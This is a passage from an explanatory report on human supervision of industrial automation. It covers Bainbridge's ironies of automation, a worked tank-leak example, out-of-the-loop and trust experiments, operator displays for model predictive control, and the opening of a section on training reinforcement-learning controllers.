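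Finally, Bainbridge argues that a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person, weighs more variables and applies more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that each decision is correct, and can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough for the task, it is a doubtful standard for accepting the computer's decisions. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she writes. She concludes that if operators must follow the decisions in detail, the computer has to make them by a method and at a pace that people can follow, even where another method would be more efficient.

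This step is the most relevant to learned controllers, but it still leaves some supervision possible. An operator who could not have computed the two valve positions at Yokkaichi can still see that the level is drifting or that the waste-heat source has gone cold. However, this works only if the plant's readings show that something is wrong, and a good controller can keep them normal despite a problem.

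### How a controller can hide a leak

Bainbridge observes that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes the failure causes, so that no trend shows until the variable is beyond control. In a simple example, a tank supplies 100 m³ of liquid an hour to the rest of the plant. A controller holds the tank's level steady by adjusting an inlet valve, which admits 160 m³ an hour when fully open. At first the valve is 62.5% open (100/160).

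A leak then starts and grows by 10 m³/h every hour. The controller opens the valve to replace what is lost, so after *t* hours the opening is

$$\text{valve opening} = \frac{100 + 10t}{160} \qquad (t \le 6)$$

At six hours the valve is fully open, so the controller can't increase the inflow. From then on the leak exceeds the spare inflow by 10(*t* − 6) m³/h, and the tank falls 5(*t* − 6)² m³ below target. A low-level alarm set at 20 m³ below target sounds at hour eight.

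| Hours since the leak began | Leak (m³/h) | Inlet valve | Contents compared with target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 62.5% | on target |
| 1 | 10 | 68.8% | on target |
| 3 | 30 | 81.3% | on target |
| 6 | 60 | 100% | on target |
| 7 | 70 | 100% | 5 m³ low |
| 8 | 80 | 100% | 20 m³ low, alarm |

By the time of the alarm, 320 m³ has escaped and the leak is nearly as large as the plant's whole supply. Switching to manual doesn't help, because the valve is already fully open. Without any control, the valve would have stayed at 62.5% and the same alarm would have sounded after two hours, with a leak of 20 m³/h and 20 m³ lost. The controller kept the plant supplied for longer, but it delayed the warning by six hours.

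The valve position showed the leak from the first hour, but only to someone who knew how to read it. The valve would also open to 68.8% if the plant drew 110 m³/h instead of 100. To tell a leak from higher demand, an operator has to compare the inflow with the outflow, which is the mass balance that nobody could see at Milford Haven. An operator who used to set this valve by hand would know that 100 m³/h needs about 62% and might find 75% odd, but one who has only watched the level has no reason to look at the valve. A controller with several valves can also spread the compensation among them, so each one moves less.

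Strauch describes an aircraft accident with the same structure. A Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet when one of its four engines lost power and the uneven thrust pushed the nose to one side. The autopilot held the course by steering harder and harder against it. When the autopilot reached its limit, it sounded an alert and disengaged, and the aircraft went into a steep, spiralling dive. Seconds before the aircraft would have hit the water, the forces of the dive pulled out the landing gear, which slowed it enough for the pilots to recover and land. The investigators faulted the captain for not monitoring the instruments properly, and suggested that taking manual control as soon as the engine failed would probably have prevented the accident.

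Bainbridge proposes that the automatic system check its own movements for anything unusual and fail obviously instead of degrading gracefully. In the tank, an alarm on the difference between inflow and outflow could sound in the first hours. But engineers have to think of that alarm in advance, and the operator is still the only check on faults they did not foresee.

### Experiments on being out of the loop

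People who must step in after watching automation respond more slowly and less well, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. In an early experiment by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel, which Strauch cites, people detected failures better when they controlled a system manually than when they monitored an automatic one.

*The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment on the cause of this loss of understanding. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. The experiment varied how much of the decision the system took over, and then the system failed. People with low situation awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and how much awareness participants lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and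 Kiris considered lost skill, poor vigilance and changed feedback as explanations, and concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing of information. On this account, a person can look at every reading and still understand the situation less well than someone who has to use the readings to decide.

Automation's effect on operators depends on which part of the work it takes over. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, had 30 people perform a dynamic control task at various levels of automation, which failed several times. Automating the execution of actions helped performance most in normal conditions but hurt recovery when the automation failed. Automating the choice between options reduced workload and raised situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly. A learned controller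 that sets valve positions directly, as at Yokkaichi, automates both the choice and its execution.

Bainbridge also reports some contrary results. In one study, people controlling a single loop did better manually, but in a complex cockpit simulator they did better with an autopilot. In another, pilots flying on autopilot planned less deeply in bad weather, presumably because the autopilot was handling it, but planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. Automation can free attention for understanding a problem if the operator knows there is one, but the tank's operator has no sign of a problem for the first six hours.

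### Trust and self-confidence

Operators can stay in the loop by switching the controller off. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators ran the process by hand at night unless managers were on site. She links this to skill, because operators value knowing that they could take over, and monitoring alone is very boring but carries a lot of responsibility.

John Lee and Neville Moray studied how people choose between automatic and manual control in two experiments, published in 1992 and 1994. Participants ran a simulated plant that pasteurised orange juice, and could switch its pumps and heating between automatic and manual control at any time. The experimenters introduced faults. Participants rated how much they trusted the automatic control and, in the second experiment, how confident they were in controlling the plant themselves.

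In the first experiment, trust fell when a fault appeared and recovered only gradually, even after participants had learned to work around the fault. The second, *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation*, showed that participants' choice of control mode depended on their self-confidence as well as their trust. They tended to use automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves, and manual control when the reverse was true. Individuals also had a lasting preference for one mode or the other, and tended to stay in whichever mode they were using.

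This result suggests that fading skill also makes operators less likely to turn off a controller they have begun to distrust. Suppose an experienced operator rates trust in the column's controller at 7 out of 10 and self-confidence at 8, and often runs the column manually. After five years of watching, the same operator may rate self-confidence at 4. If a run of strange valve moves then lowers trust to 5, the operator leaves the controller on, expecting to do even worse manually. Lee and Moray did not run their plant for years, so this is an extrapolation. If it holds, operators' leaving a controller on through a long disturbance is poor evidence that they think it is working well.

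Workload also affects whether people use automation, though not always as designers expect. Bainbridge quotes a report that people let a computer handle most assignments when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. In another study, operators performed worse with a computer aid than without it because they still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the aid. A MITRE (2021) review of complacency in automated systems reproduces a diagram of proposed influences on people's use of automation, in which some links still had no experimental support.

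### Does more automation make failures worse?

If passivity causes the problem, a failure should do more harm when the machine had been doing more of the task. Researchers call the machine's share of the task the "degree of automation". It is higher when the machine decides and acts than when it only collects or analyses information. The predicted trade-off is called the lumberjack effect, from the saying that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves routine work and reduces workload, but it lowers situation awareness and worsens performance when the automation fails.

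Linda Onnasch and three colleagues tested this in 2014 with a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. They included eighteen studies that varied the degree of automation and measured performance on the automated task. Each study also measured either performance after an unexpected failure or situation awareness before it. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) reports that all four parts of the prediction held. A lecture hosted by NASA presents the trade-off as a general rule for designers.

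Greg Jamieson, an engineer at the University of Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, of the Halden nuclear research programme in Norway, doubted that the meta-analysis applied to control rooms. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they point out that only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students, and one of those four tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise. None of the four showed a significant loss of situation awareness or of performance after a failure. But the meta-analysis gave a study a rank correlation of 0 whenever the degrees of automation did not differ significantly. A zero from a small study is weak evidence of no effect, and one of the four had only six participants.

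Jamieson and Skraaning's *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) also presents results from nuclear control-room simulators. In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from cold start-up to 50% power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. Experts reviewed the performance data, videos and interviews and identified 17 cases in which the crew was probably out of the loop, and 127 in which it was in the loop. When they examined the 17 closely, they did not find the expected decline in performance. However, the study compared displays, staffing and scenario complexity, not degrees of automation.

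Two further experiments varied how much of the operating procedures a computer carried out. In the first, automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no effect on performance during failures, situation awareness or workload, but most participants were engineers working alone. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019) reports the second, in which eight licensed crews each worked in four conditions, from manual procedures to highly automated ones. The crews tested a set of pressure relief valves, one of which stuck open, and had to close another valve to block it. The stuck valve mattered again in a later disturbance and after the reactor shut down.

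More automation did not slow the crews' response to the stuck valve, worsen their performance or reduce their workload. Their situation awareness scores rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction. But at higher degrees of automation, the crews rated their cooperation with the system as worse and reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty, and both effects were statistically clear.

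Wickens and colleagues raised five objections:

- **The wrong failure.** A valve in the plant failed, while the prediction concerns failures of the automation.
- **The awareness measure.** After each scenario, operators rated how important various process parameters had been. Someone can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open.
- **The operators' ratings.** These supported the trade-off, and the experimenters gave them too little weight.
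- **The sample.** Eight crews may be too few to show a difference.
- **Routine work.** The experiment did not measure it, so it could not test a trade-off between routine work and failures.

The experimenters addressed the objection about the amount of data with a larger analysis that included two more scenarios. It had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for, but again found no effect on response time or performance. They suggested that the poor ratings might be a reaction to unfamiliar automation. They also noted that the procedure system had stopped because the stuck valve left a condition for its next step unmet.

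The objection about the awareness measure is convincing, so the experiment is weak evidence that automation improves awareness. The objection about the type of failure is less convincing, because operators also need to detect faults like the one in the tank, where the plant fails while the controller works perfectly. But the nuclear experiment did not test camouflage, where a controller hides a fault by compensating for it, for example by opening a valve further every hour to keep a level steady. A procedure system goes through written steps that licensed operators already know, and it stops when a step fails. The result is therefore good reason to reject a universal rule that more automation makes every failure worse, but it is weak evidence about a controller that continuously compensates by a rule nobody wrote down.

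The experiments on both sides have another limit. Participants usually see several failures in one session, and people detect later failures better than the first. An operator supervising a reliable controller may wait months for the first failure.

A single degree of automation also describes plants poorly. In a 1998 study at Halden, experts classified six scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification by counting how often, and for how long, controllers, protections and automatic programs were active. Depending on the formula, they could justify almost any ranking. The butadiene column is hard to rate for the same reason, since it combines two automated valves, a manual setpoint and an interlock that acts on its own. To protect operators' understanding, an engineer can instead ask, for example, which decisions operators still make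 each shift and which faults the controller would hide from them.

### Later reassessments

In 2017, Strauch found that accidents since 1983 supported Bainbridge's argument. In 1984, 2009 and 2013, airliners crashed or ran off the runway because pilots had left an automatic throttle to control the speed and did not notice that the speed was wrong. Airlines study accident reports closely, and Strauch considers it rare for them to repeat an error like this.

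His case from the process industries is an oil pipeline that ruptured in Michigan in 2010. Alarms sounded almost immediately in the control centre in Edmonton, Canada. The operators thought the alarms indicated a gap in the oil, which can form where a pipeline crosses hills. The remedy for a gap is to raise the pressure, so they ran the pumps twice, for nearly an hour and a half in total, and forced more oil out of the break. They called supervisors, who agreed with the diagnosis. The error lasted more than 17 hours, until an employee at the site told them about the rupture. More than 800,000 gallons of oil escaped. Bainbridge had warned that calling a supervisor does not help if the supervisor is out of practice too.

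A collection of accidents cannot show how often automation causes harm, because nobody investigates the flights and shifts on which it prevented an error. Strauch acknowledges that accidents have become less frequent in aviation, refining and nuclear power while automation has spread. In 1983, the United States was having two or three major airline accidents a year, and by 2017 it had gone four years without a fatal jet accident. He credits better equipment, procedures, oversight and training, among other things. Bainbridge's argument is compatible with this record, because a controller can reduce the number of disturbances and still leave operators less able to handle the ones that remain.

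*The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) questions the assumption that a machine can replace a person in one task without changing the rest of the work. Designers tend to assume this, and according to the paper, Bainbridge did not address it explicitly. The assumption holds only if the parts of a system do not affect each other. When a controller took over the 15-minute adjustments at Yokkaichi, operators also lost the occasion to read the level, the steam flow and the waste heat together.

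Hollnagel and Dekker also object to treating people's departures from procedure as a defect, because procedures never cover every situation and people have to adjust to handle the rest. They cite hospital teams who had to relabel and rearrange the channels of a new patient monitor before each operation to get a usable display, which the teams came to call the "normal" screen. Hollnagel and Dekker argue that designers who try to eliminate such variation remove something that keeps the system working.

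The essay offers no new data and no test for telling a useful adjustment from a dangerous one. Bypassing the interlock at Institute also made up for a design defect, and for years it looked useful.

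## What did model predictive control teach about supervising an optimiser?

Bainbridge doubted that an operator could check the decisions of a computer that weighs more variables than a person can. Refineries have used such computers since about 1980 for model predictive control (MPC), the optimiser that sits above the PID loops. *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Control* (Lu, 2014), a lecture by a Honeywell engineer, reports that industry had put close to 10,000 MPC controllers into service by 2014. Engineers write down an MPC controller's goals, limits and rule for acting, so it is not a learned controller in this report's sense. But like a learned controller, it moves several valves together for reasons that no single reading shows, so its operators have had decades of practice at similar supervision.

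### Two calculations, repeated every minute

A refinery's MPC does two calculations each time it runs, often once a minute. The first, a linear program, finds the most profitable state the plant could settle in. The second plans how to get there. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues describe this arrangement at a refinery in Burnaby, Canada, in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*.

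The linear program uses the plant's gains. The gain *k*ᵢⱼ is how far CV *j* eventually moves when MV *i* moves by one unit and the other MVs stay where they are. If opening a steam valve by one point finally raises a temperature by 0.5 °C, the gain is 0.5. Engineers also give each MV a cost *c*ᵢ per unit of movement, which is negative if raising that MV makes money. The program then chooses the changes in the MVs that solve

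$$\min \sum_i c_i\,\Delta MV_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta CV_j=\sum_i k_{ij}\,\Delta MV_i$$

$$\Delta CV_j^{\min}\le \Delta CV_j\le \Delta CV_j^{\max},\qquad \Delta MV_i^{\min}\le \Delta MV_i\le \Delta MV_i^{\max}$$

Because every expression is linear, the best solution lies at a corner where several limits meet. There, the number of MVs still free to move equals the number of CVs at their limits. The program never breaks an MV limit. If no moves can satisfy all the CV limits, it drops the CVs that engineers ranked as least important and solves the problem again. An operator may therefore see a CV outside its limits while the controller is working as designed.

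The second calculation takes the resulting targets and plans a series of moves. In a standard form, it minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{P}\sum_j q_j\left(\widehat{CV}_j(t)-CV_j^{*}\right)^2+\sum_{t=0}^{M-1}\sum_i r_i\,\Delta MV_i(t)^2$$

Here $\widehat{CV}_j(t)$ is the predicted value of a CV *t* steps ahead, and $CV_j^{*}$ is its target. The controller predicts *P* steps ahead and plans *M* moves. The weights *q* set how much each CV matters, and the weights *r* penalise large moves. The controller makes only the first move, then measures the plant again and recalculates the whole plan.

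A valve may therefore move because the linear program has set a new target for it, or because the planner is still moving it towards the previous one. An operator who sees only the valve position cannot tell which.

### Why a valve can reverse

Elnawawi and colleagues illustrate how tightening one limit can make the best move for an MV change direction. The same thing happens in a problem small enough to solve by hand. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the moves of two valves from their present positions, with a maximum of 5 either way. Profit is 2*u*₁ + *u*₂, and two CVs have upper limits:

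$$CV_1=u_1+u_2\le 4,\qquad CV_2=u_1-u_2\le 2$$

Profit is highest with both CVs at their limits. Adding the two equations gives 2*u*₁ = 6, so valve 1 opens by 3, valve 2 opens by 1, and the profit is 7.

Suppose an operator lowers the CV1 limit from 4 to 1 before these moves begin, perhaps to protect a pump. The best solution becomes *u*₁ = 1.5 and *u*₂ = −0.5, with a profit of 2.5. Valve 2 now closes even though opening it adds to profit, so someone watching that valve might well suspect a fault.

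This happens because opening either valve by one unit uses one unit of the room under the CV1 limit, but valve 1 adds 2 to profit and valve 2 adds only 1. Once CV1 is at its limit, closing valve 2 by one unit makes room to open valve 1 by one unit, for a net gain of 1. The program makes this exchange until CV2, the difference between the valves, also reaches its limit. It stops at *u*₂ = 1 when the CV1 limit is 4, and at *u*₂ = −0.5 when it is 1.

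*Data Visualization for Large-Scale Model Predictive Control* (Elnawawi, 2020) defines a limit's shadow price as the change in the best achievable profit per unit change in the limit. Raising the CV1 limit by one unit lets both valves open by another 0.5, so its shadow price is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. Raising the CV2 limit by one unit opens valve 1 by another 0.5 and closes valve 2 by 0.5, so its shadow price is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. The operator cut the CV1 limit by three units, which reduced profit by 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, from 7 to 2.5.

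The prices also show why valve 2's own profit is a poor guide to its movement. Opening it by one unit uses room in CV1 worth 1.5 and frees room in CV2 worth 0.5. The net cost of 1 cancels the valve's own profit of 1. The valves' own limits of 5 have a shadow price of zero because neither valve is near them, so relaxing them would not change the result.

For a large controller, engineers do this analysis by "partial pivoting", which rearranges the gain table to show how the free MVs respond to the limits in force. In the example, the result is

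$$u_1=\tfrac{1}{2}(CV_1+CV_2),\qquad u_2=\tfrac{1}{2}(CV_1-CV_2)$$

Each unit off the CV1 limit therefore closes both valves by half a unit. Elnawawi and colleagues warn that pivoting can reverse the sign of a gain or make it zero, so an operator who reasons from the ordinary gain table may expect the wrong move. The pivoted table also changes whenever a different limit comes into force, so an operator who has learned every gain in the plant could still mispredict the controller if they don't know which limits are active.

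### The MPC Elucidator

In *The MPC elucidator*, Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues (2002) analysed the judgements that MPC operators must make. They found that the existing displays, tables of numbers spread over several pages, did not effectively support monitoring, diagnosis or control.

MIT OpenCourseWare's 2004 lecture slides, *Nuclear and Process Control Plants*, reproduce some of the old screens. According to the slides, a typical controller has 20 to 30 CVs, 6 to 8 MVs, and two or three disturbances it can measure but not change, such as the air temperature. One page covers a single CV, a temperature in a catalytic cracker. It shows the present value (579.3), the value at which the temperature should settle, and the limits (400 and 600), among two dozen tuning settings such as the number of bad readings allowed. A separate page shows the gains in a grid of 15 rows and 11 columns. To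 explain valve 2's reversal with such screens, an operator would have to open the pages for both CVs, notice that both CVs are at their limits, and remember this while finding four gains in the grid.

The redesign puts the variables on one overview, with alerts and small trend graphs. A symbol for each variable shows its value against two sets of limits, the operator's own and the wider ones that engineers set. The symbol changes when the value nears or crosses the operator's limit. Other marks show that a valve is fully open or closed, or that the optimiser is set to raise a variable, lower it or return it to a resting value. The slides also stress keeping a log of performance and letting operators ask "what if" before they make a change.

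These marks would give an operator much of the explanation for the reversal, because they would show both CVs at their limits. But the direction mark could mislead. It depends on the sign of the variable's own cost, so it would show valve 2 as a variable to raise while the controller was closing it. Only the what-if function would show the operator in advance that a lower CV1 limit closes the valve.

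Guerlain and colleagues conclude that a good interface can improve understanding of how the automation works. Their abstract describes a design case study and reports no trial in which operators predicted moves or diagnosed faults with the old and new displays. According to Elnawawi, the designers consulted users extensively, but contacts in industry said that fewer plants had adopted the display than expected. Elnawawi also reports that the designers themselves said some symbols may be hard to interpret and a single picture may not be able to show all of a controller's many relationships.

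### Burnaby, two decades later

In 2021, Elnawawi and colleagues found that many of the same problems remained in commercial MPC packages, which still relied on static tables and message logs. By then, controllers could be much larger. The one on Burnaby's catalytic cracker has 64 CVs and 44 inputs, which are either MVs or feedforward variables (disturbances that the controller measures and allows for). Each of the 108 variables has a measured value, a target and two limits, so there are more than 400 trends to look through.

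The team reconstructed two incidents from the refinery's records. In one, from January 2020, the controller suddenly cut the feed to the cracker. The cause was downstream, in a column that removes light gases from the product, so an operator who looked for it at the feed end would not have found it. For several hours, the controller had been adding steam to that column to keep its temperature and bottom composition within limits. The extra steam raised the pressure difference across the column until the controller had to reduce the feed. Plant engineers thought the problem most likely began with a lighter crude oil and a build-up of light gas.

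In the other incident, in September 2019, the cracking temperature dropped repeatedly over about 14 hours. A pressure difference that keeps hot catalyst flowing in the right direction had fallen to its lower limit. If that flow reverses, hydrocarbons can enter the vessel where air burns the catalyst clean, and may explode. Three MVs could raise the pressure difference. One was already at its limit, and the costs that engineers had set made the controller adjust the cracking temperature before the feed rate. An operator who saw only the falling temperature might have switched the controller off and raised the temperature again, working against the safety limit that the controller was acting to maintain.

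To find such causes faster, the team designed a coloured chart with a row for each variable and time running from left to right. The colour shows whether the variable is free, at its upper or lower limit, or temporarily dropped by the program. The user removes every row whose colour did not change during the incident, groups the remaining rows by similarity and looks up the gains that connect them. For the feed cut, this reduced 108 variables to about 30. According to the paper, isolating the key variables takes a few minutes.

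That estimate comes from the designers, who worked on past incidents with help from the plant's engineers. They collected informal comments from engineers but did no formal usability study, so nobody knows whether an operator on shift would reach the right answer, or how fast. The filter also hides any limit that someone tightened weeks earlier and forgot, because the limit stays the same colour throughout the incident and the first step removes its row. The instructions say that users can check the removed rows later, but by then the chart has directed their attention elsewhere. Forgotten limits are among the most common faults at the refinery, according to Elnawawi.

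### Fooling the controller, or turning it off

Better displays help operators find out what an optimiser is doing, but Krebsbach and Musliner argue that they don't solve the main problem, which is that the automation has too little information about the plant. They call the false temperature setpoint at the catalytic cracker that lost half its air a "foolie", one of a class of tricks that operators need because nothing in the control system checks a controller's assumptions. The false setpoint also stays on the screen, where the next shift could mistake it for a real target.

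A simpler remedy is to switch the optimiser off. Krebsbach and Musliner describe refinery optimisers as all-or-nothing, meaning that the operator either runs all the functions an optimiser controls or takes no part in them. Operators usually turn the optimiser off in an abnormal situation, but by then it has driven the plant to the extremes of its operating limits, so conditions can get worse very quickly when one of the optimiser's assumptions fails.

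The two-valve example shows why. The program runs both CVs exactly at their limits, so any disturbance that raises CV1 immediately pushes it over its limit. Someone controlling the valves by hand would probably keep CV1 at about 3, since people find it very hard to hold a plant at five or ten limits together. At a shadow price of 1.5, this one-unit margin reduces profit by 1.5. An integrator interviewed in *Under the Hood with MPC* (Hebert, 2012) calls the margin a "safety cushion" and counts its removal among the benefits of MPC. The same margin gives an operator time to work out what is wrong after taking over, so part of the optimiser's profit comes from removing that time. The integrator adds that MPC is not designed for abnormal situations at all.

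Krebsbach and Musliner want operators to have an automatic partner with a detailed model of the plant. They helped develop one for refineries, AEGIS, which keeps an explicit model of the plant's layout, the goals of each part, its present state and any suspected malfunctions. The model would record that the temperature loop depends on a full air supply. If the air failed, AEGIS might detect it, or the operator could report that the unit was losing air. AEGIS would then work out the consequences, so nobody would need to enter a false setpoint.

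This would remove a real burden from operators, but it moves the difficulty to whoever writes the model. The system can check the air supply only if an engineer has recorded that the loop depends on it, and the dangerous assumptions are often those that nobody has written down. The operator would also have to judge whether AEGIS's picture of the plant was correct. Krebsbach and Musliner support their argument with incidents from visits to more than five refineries, including over a week of formal observation. These incidents show that the problem exists, but the paper gives no results from operators working with AEGIS, so it does not show that such a partner would do better than a good display.

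### Why operators narrow the limits

Operators can also leave MPC running but tighten its limits until it can hardly move anything, which engineers call clamping. This is harder to see than switching it off. Operators often have a good reason at first, such as a faulty instrument or a temporary condition in the plant. Guerlain and colleagues observed that conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then people may have forgotten to restore the limits.

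In the two-valve example, suppose the operator distrusts the reversal and locks valve 2 at its starting position. Later the pump is repaired and the CV1 limit goes back to 4. Valve 1 can now open by only 2 before CV2 reaches its limit. The profit is 4 instead of 7, and CV1 stays at 2, well below its limit, so an operator looking only at CV1 can't tell why the controller has stopped there.

With more variables, a forgotten clamp can also produce strange moves, because the controller has to use other MVs, such as the feed rate, in place of the one it has lost. Operators who find these moves suspicious may add more clamps. In *Switching off*, Boder, a control consultant, describes where this can lead. Boder was called to a refinery where the optimiser for a catalytic cracker had been off for quite a while. Over time, the operators had clamped most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures,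 and many of the CV limits, which left the optimiser with nothing to adjust. Boder says operators often do not realise that their own changes have stopped the optimiser from working.

One answer is to lock some of the limits so that operators can change only the essential ones or switch the whole controller off. This prevents harmful clamps, and when operators switch the controller off, engineers have to deal with the cause. But it also stops a good operator from adapting the controller to a condition the engineers did not foresee. Boder reports that few sites lock limits this way and most give operators as much freedom as possible.

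### Why operators switch it off

*Model Predictive Control in Industry* (Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues) describes two ways operators react when they lose confidence in MPC. Some switch it off whenever they do not understand a move, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. Others hand over all responsibility to it and blame it for every problem in the process.

Even a correct move can start this. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a paper machine, where steam pressure in two dryer sections controls the moisture of the paper at two points. A disturbance pushes both moistures off target. With two separate loops, the first moisture returns to target, but the second loop runs out of steam pressure and its moisture stays off. MPC lets the first moisture drop below target because this brings the second one closer. To someone used to single loops, the controller appears to have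 overreacted. Forbes and colleagues suggest showing operators the controller's predictions of where the process will go, highlighting the limits that keep a CV off target, and discussing examples like this one with them.

Researchers have also watched operators step in at real plants. *Understanding your user* (Husøy, Enkerud and Graven, 2013) reports on visits by the control-system supplier ABB to five oil and gas sites in Norway and India, where two or three researchers spent three or four days in each control room. On several occasions, operators who were clearly uncomfortable with what MPC was doing switched to manual, steadied the process and then handed it back. The researchers add that even with a state-of-the-art interface, operators may find manual control easier than adjusting MPC's settings.

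These interventions may have been wise. Boder lists several sound reasons for switching MPC off, including a missing limit, a model that no longer matches the plant, and a controller that does not help. Other reasons concern the operators, who may have missed the training or prefer to run the unit themselves. Operators who have a problem with one part of a large controller also tend to switch off the whole. Forbes and colleagues therefore see advantages in splitting it into several small ones, because operators can predict each one more easily and can switch one off while the others keep running. However, no single program then balances the whole process, as one did at Burnaby when trouble in a downstream column required a cut in the feed.

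### How often MPC is off

The available figures are old. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* (2006) cites a Shell survey in which advanced controllers were on for 86% of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants that found 77%. Over a year, those figures mean about 51 and 84 days off. The article says that applications commonly deliver only half their original value within three years, and it divides them by what happens to them:

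| Share of MPC applications | Support they receive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Not stated | Fail within months |
| 40% | Inadequate, with no monitoring | Fail within about three years |
| 25% | Good, but with no monitoring | Keep working, with reduced benefits |
| 10% | Adequate, with online monitoring | Deliver increasing benefits |

The article argues for monitoring software and does not explain how it arrived at these shares, so they are better read as a practitioner's estimate than a measurement. Some companies expected much more. In a 2013 lecture, the Norwegian oil company Statoil described normal operation as having MPC on at least 99% of the time, its standard for its own projects, which included operator training and continuous maintenance.

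None of these percentages measures how well operators understand MPC. A controller with every limit clamped still counts as on, and the time off includes hours when operators were right to switch it off.

### Testing operators' confidence directly

A simulator can show whether operators switch MPC off at the right times, because an experimenter can decide when the controller is wrong. *A Test Environment to Evaluate the Integration of Operators* (Lindscheid, Bremer and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulator for operators working with nonlinear MPC. It notes that operators readily accept simple control loops because cause and effect are clear. Four years later, *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control* (Ranjan and Kaisare) still reported few studies that measured the difficulties operators have with MPC.

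Their testbed, at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, simulates two reactors and a separator, with nine measurements and nine valves. A raw material turns into the desired product, which turns into an unwanted one if the temperature is too high. MPC controls the composition by setting temperature targets for ordinary control loops to meet. The experimenters can introduce disturbances and failures, including failures of the automation. Participants work at screens like those of a DCS, while the computer logs every keystroke and mouse movement. The experimenters can also track participants' eyes and record their brain activity.

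The testbed is meant to help researchers understand operators' confidence in MPC, but the published summary describes the equipment and gives no results. The testbed could also measure operators' understanding, which confidence ratings do not measure. An experimenter could lower a limit, ask operators which way each temperature target will move, and compare their answers with what the controller does. The testbed's MPC screen is a table of numbers, the format that Guerlain and colleagues criticised in 2002, so the same test could finally compare that format with a redesigned display.

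## How does a learned controller decide, and how do plants supervise one today?

An MPC controller recalculates its moves every minute from a model, an objective and limits that engineers wrote down. A learned controller does most of its calculating beforehand, in training. On the plant, its policy turns the current measurements into an action without showing which limits affected that action or what moves will come next. The behavior an operator can expect depends largely on how engineers trained the controller and what safeguards they put around it.

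### Training on a simulator

The state is the set of measurements the policy receives. For the butadiene column, these might be the level, both valve positions, the waste heat temperature and the outdoor temperature. The action is whatever the policy may set, here the two valve positions. After each action, the simulator computes the next state, and a formula written by engineers scores the result as a single number, the reward.

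An untrained policy acts more or less at random, so engineers normally start on a simulator. The training program keeps an estimate, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that will follow if the controller takes action *a* in state *s*. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a standard way to correct the estimate after each step:

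$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[r+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))-Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state, and π(*s*′) is the action the current policy would take there. The step size α determines how far one experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the level is 54%, the policy opens the steam valve by three points, and the level falls to 51% for a reward of −7. The program's estimate of future reward from there on is −2. With γ = 0.9, the action's value from this trial is −7 + 0.9 × (−2) = −8.8. If the old estimate for this action was −12 and α is 0.5, the new estimate is −10.4, so opening the valve by three points now looks better than before. The program then changes the policy to take the action with the highest estimate in each state, and runs the simulator again.

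In practice, a neural network or similar function stores the estimates, so what the program learns at a level of 54% also shifts its estimates for 53% and 55%. The function also returns an estimate for 80%, even if training never reached that level.

Yokogawa developed the algorithm used at Yokkaichi, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of its inventors, says in Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* that FKDPP needs only about 30 learning trials because Yokogawa built its knowledge of process control into the algorithm.

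A policy trained in a simulator also learns the simulator's mistakes. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) built a simulator of hotel cooling from the buildings' own records. The existing controllers had opened the chilled-water valves when rooms were hot, so open valves coincided with hot rooms in the records. For some units, the simulator reproduced this association instead of the cooling that an open valve causes. The team eventually dropped the simulator and trained directly on recorded sequences of measurements and valve moves.

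### How one weight changes the behaviour

A simple reward for the column has one term for the level and one for steam:

$$r=-w_L\,e^2-w_S\,x$$

The error *e* is the level minus its 50% target at the end of a 15-minute period. The variable *x* is how many points the steam valve stands above the position that would hold the level steady. Suppose each point lowers the level by one percentage point over the period. Starting from 54%, the error at the end is 4 − *x*. A controller that looks only one period ahead gets the most reward at

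$$x=4-\frac{w_S}{2w_L}$$

| Steam weight *w*_S (with *w*_L = 1) | Valve move at a level of 54% | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | opens 3 points | 51% |
| 4 | opens 2 points | 52% |
| 8 | none | 54% |

The target is 50% in every row. With a steam weight of 8, the controller does not correct a level of 54%, so an operator who knew only the target would reasonably think it had failed.

The discount factor matters as well. Letting the level rise saves steam once, but the level error then costs reward in every later period. For a controller that adds up all future reward, discounted by γ, the best resting level is

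$$50+\frac{w_S(1-\gamma)}{2w_L}$$

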